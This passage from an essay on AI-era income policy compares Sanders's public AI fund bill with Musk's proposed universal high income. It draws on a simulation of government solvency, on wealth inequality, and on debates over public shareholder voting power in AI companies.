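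Wossnig assumes nearly the opposite about what will be scarce. In his model, anyone can buy robots or rent similar chips, so competition pushes down the profit on hardware. The lasting profit goes to the owners of the best AI models, who can charge far more than the models cost to run. He acknowledges that this is a prediction, since the leading AI companies are still losing money.

Nobody knows which assumption is right, which is a reason to tax or own a broad range of assets. Sanders's fund would hold shares in chip makers, data centres, robot builders and model developers, so it would gain under either assumption. A tax on robots alone would miss most of the profit if Wossnig is right.

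The two papers also raise a problem for countries other than the United States. Musk has promised abundance to everyone in the world, but a cheque from the US Treasury would go to Americans. In Wossnig's model, a country like Britain, which imports its AI, sends the profit abroad as licence fees. Taxing rich residents wouldn't capture that profit, so the country would have to tax AI sales within its borders or the fees as they left.

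### Would it bankrupt the government?

Sanjeev Sanyal warns that UHI would bankrupt any government that tried it. Wossnig's simulation gives some idea of when he would be right by comparing governments that fund their spending in different ways. It models 2,000 people over 600 periods as machines take over about 95 per cent of tasks.

One group of governments pays a UBI and has running costs of 10 per cent of output, but collects an income tax of only 15 per cent. They borrow every year to cover a deficit, and their debt eventually grows explosively. Governments that collect a 30 per cent income tax, or a tax on wealth, stay solvent. Those with a wealth tax also build up a public fund from their surpluses.

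Interest causes the debt spiral. If a government owes $100 billion at 5 per cent interest and borrows to pay that interest, the debt grows by 5 per cent a year. If the economy grows by only 2 per cent a year, the debt doubles relative to the economy in about 24 years, even without any new spending. If the government also borrows each year for other spending, this happens sooner.

Two of the governments that became insolvent in the simulation owned shares in the economy's capital or ran a citizens' fund, but they still taxed too little to cover what they had promised. So a fund like Sanders's wouldn't make a $50,000 payment safe if its dividends covered only $1,030 of it.

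Solvency also did not guarantee equality. Without a government, the model's wealth Gini was about 0.63. An income tax with a UBI lowered it only slightly, to 0.58, while a wealth tax lowered it to about 0.15. The wealth tax has such a large effect partly because shares are transferred to the state at their recorded value, with no fall in price when owners have to give them up. Wossnig therefore treats the size of the effect as an upper limit, although he allows for some tax avoidance and for 2 per cent of household wealth to move abroad for each percentage point of wealth tax.

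The model assumes, unfavourably to Musk, that output grows severalfold as machines take over and then levels off, so interest rates can exceed the growth rate. If the economy kept growing by 26 per cent a year while interest rates stayed near zero, as Musk hopes, even a large debt would shrink relative to GDP. Wossnig also assumes that the economy always sells everything it can produce, which leaves out the shortage of spending that Musk thinks the cheques would fix.

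Sanyal's claim about "any government" is therefore too strong. A government that promised a high income and relied on today's taxes would very likely get into the trouble he describes, unless it created the money and accepted the effect on prices. But a government would avoid that trouble if it taxed enough to cover the payments and kept them within what the economy could support.

### Income without control

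Liu's deeper objection to a UBI, that it leaves companies to decide which jobs to automate, would apply to a high income too. Liu argues that warehouse automation at Amazon and self-checkout tills spread because executives wanted to cut labour costs, not because the technology was superior. If the state compensates the people who lose out, firms may even find it easier to automate aggressively. Liu accepts that a UBI could reduce inequality and help displaced workers, but wants workers to have more say through unions, employee ownership and changes in company law.

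The claim that a UBI would encourage automation is less certain. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a payment to everyone does not change firms' incentives to automate. Such a payment might still weaken public opposition to automation, which the model does not include.

The claim about power is stronger. After the tax, Paul and Quinn have 18 baskets each, but Olga still decides what the robots make and whether to build more. She also has the money to campaign against the tax. Sanders similarly complained to reporters that AI companies' ability to spend against their political opponents was hindering his talks with executives.

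Shared ownership doesn't automatically solve this, because a share can carry a dividend without a vote. A fund that only collected dividends would leave Olga in charge. Sanders wants the votes as well, so that the public has "the ability to stand up and say no". Under his bill, a seven-person commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint as many directors as those shares allowed. Musk controls more than 80 per cent of the votes at SpaceX, according to The Economist. If the company's AI business kept the same share structure after the split, the new shares would cut his voting power there to a little over 40 per cent.

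Critics reply that this would make companies serve political ends. The bill would let the fund's directors put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of a company's financial interests, and would protect them from lawsuits for doing so. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that the bill would override company bylaws and the shareholder votes normally needed to issue new shares. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) calls the result "an entirely new regulatory regime for the tech industry". Analysts who spoke to The Center Square expected companies to move abroad, though the bill contains rules meant to stop them.

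The bill has some protections against political control. No more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to one party, the president could remove them only for misconduct or poor performance, and the commission would have to publish its votes. But the president would choose all seven from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. If one party held the presidency and both houses of Congress, it would have great influence over every large AI company in the country.

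In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) adds that the government would have an incentive never to let these companies fail. The bill forbids the fund to bail them out, but Congress could use other money, and would be under strong pressure to do so if millions of people lived on the dividends. Sanders most wants the public to have the power to slow down dangerous products, but the same pressure could make a government reluctant to use that power when a product is profitable.

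A fund with no votes would avoid most of these problems but leave Liu's objection unanswered. Votes limited to a few matters, such as safety, might be a reasonable compromise, although people would then argue about what counted as safety. Musk's Treasury cheques involve no public shareholding, so they wouldn't politicise companies in this way, and he would keep control of his own companies.
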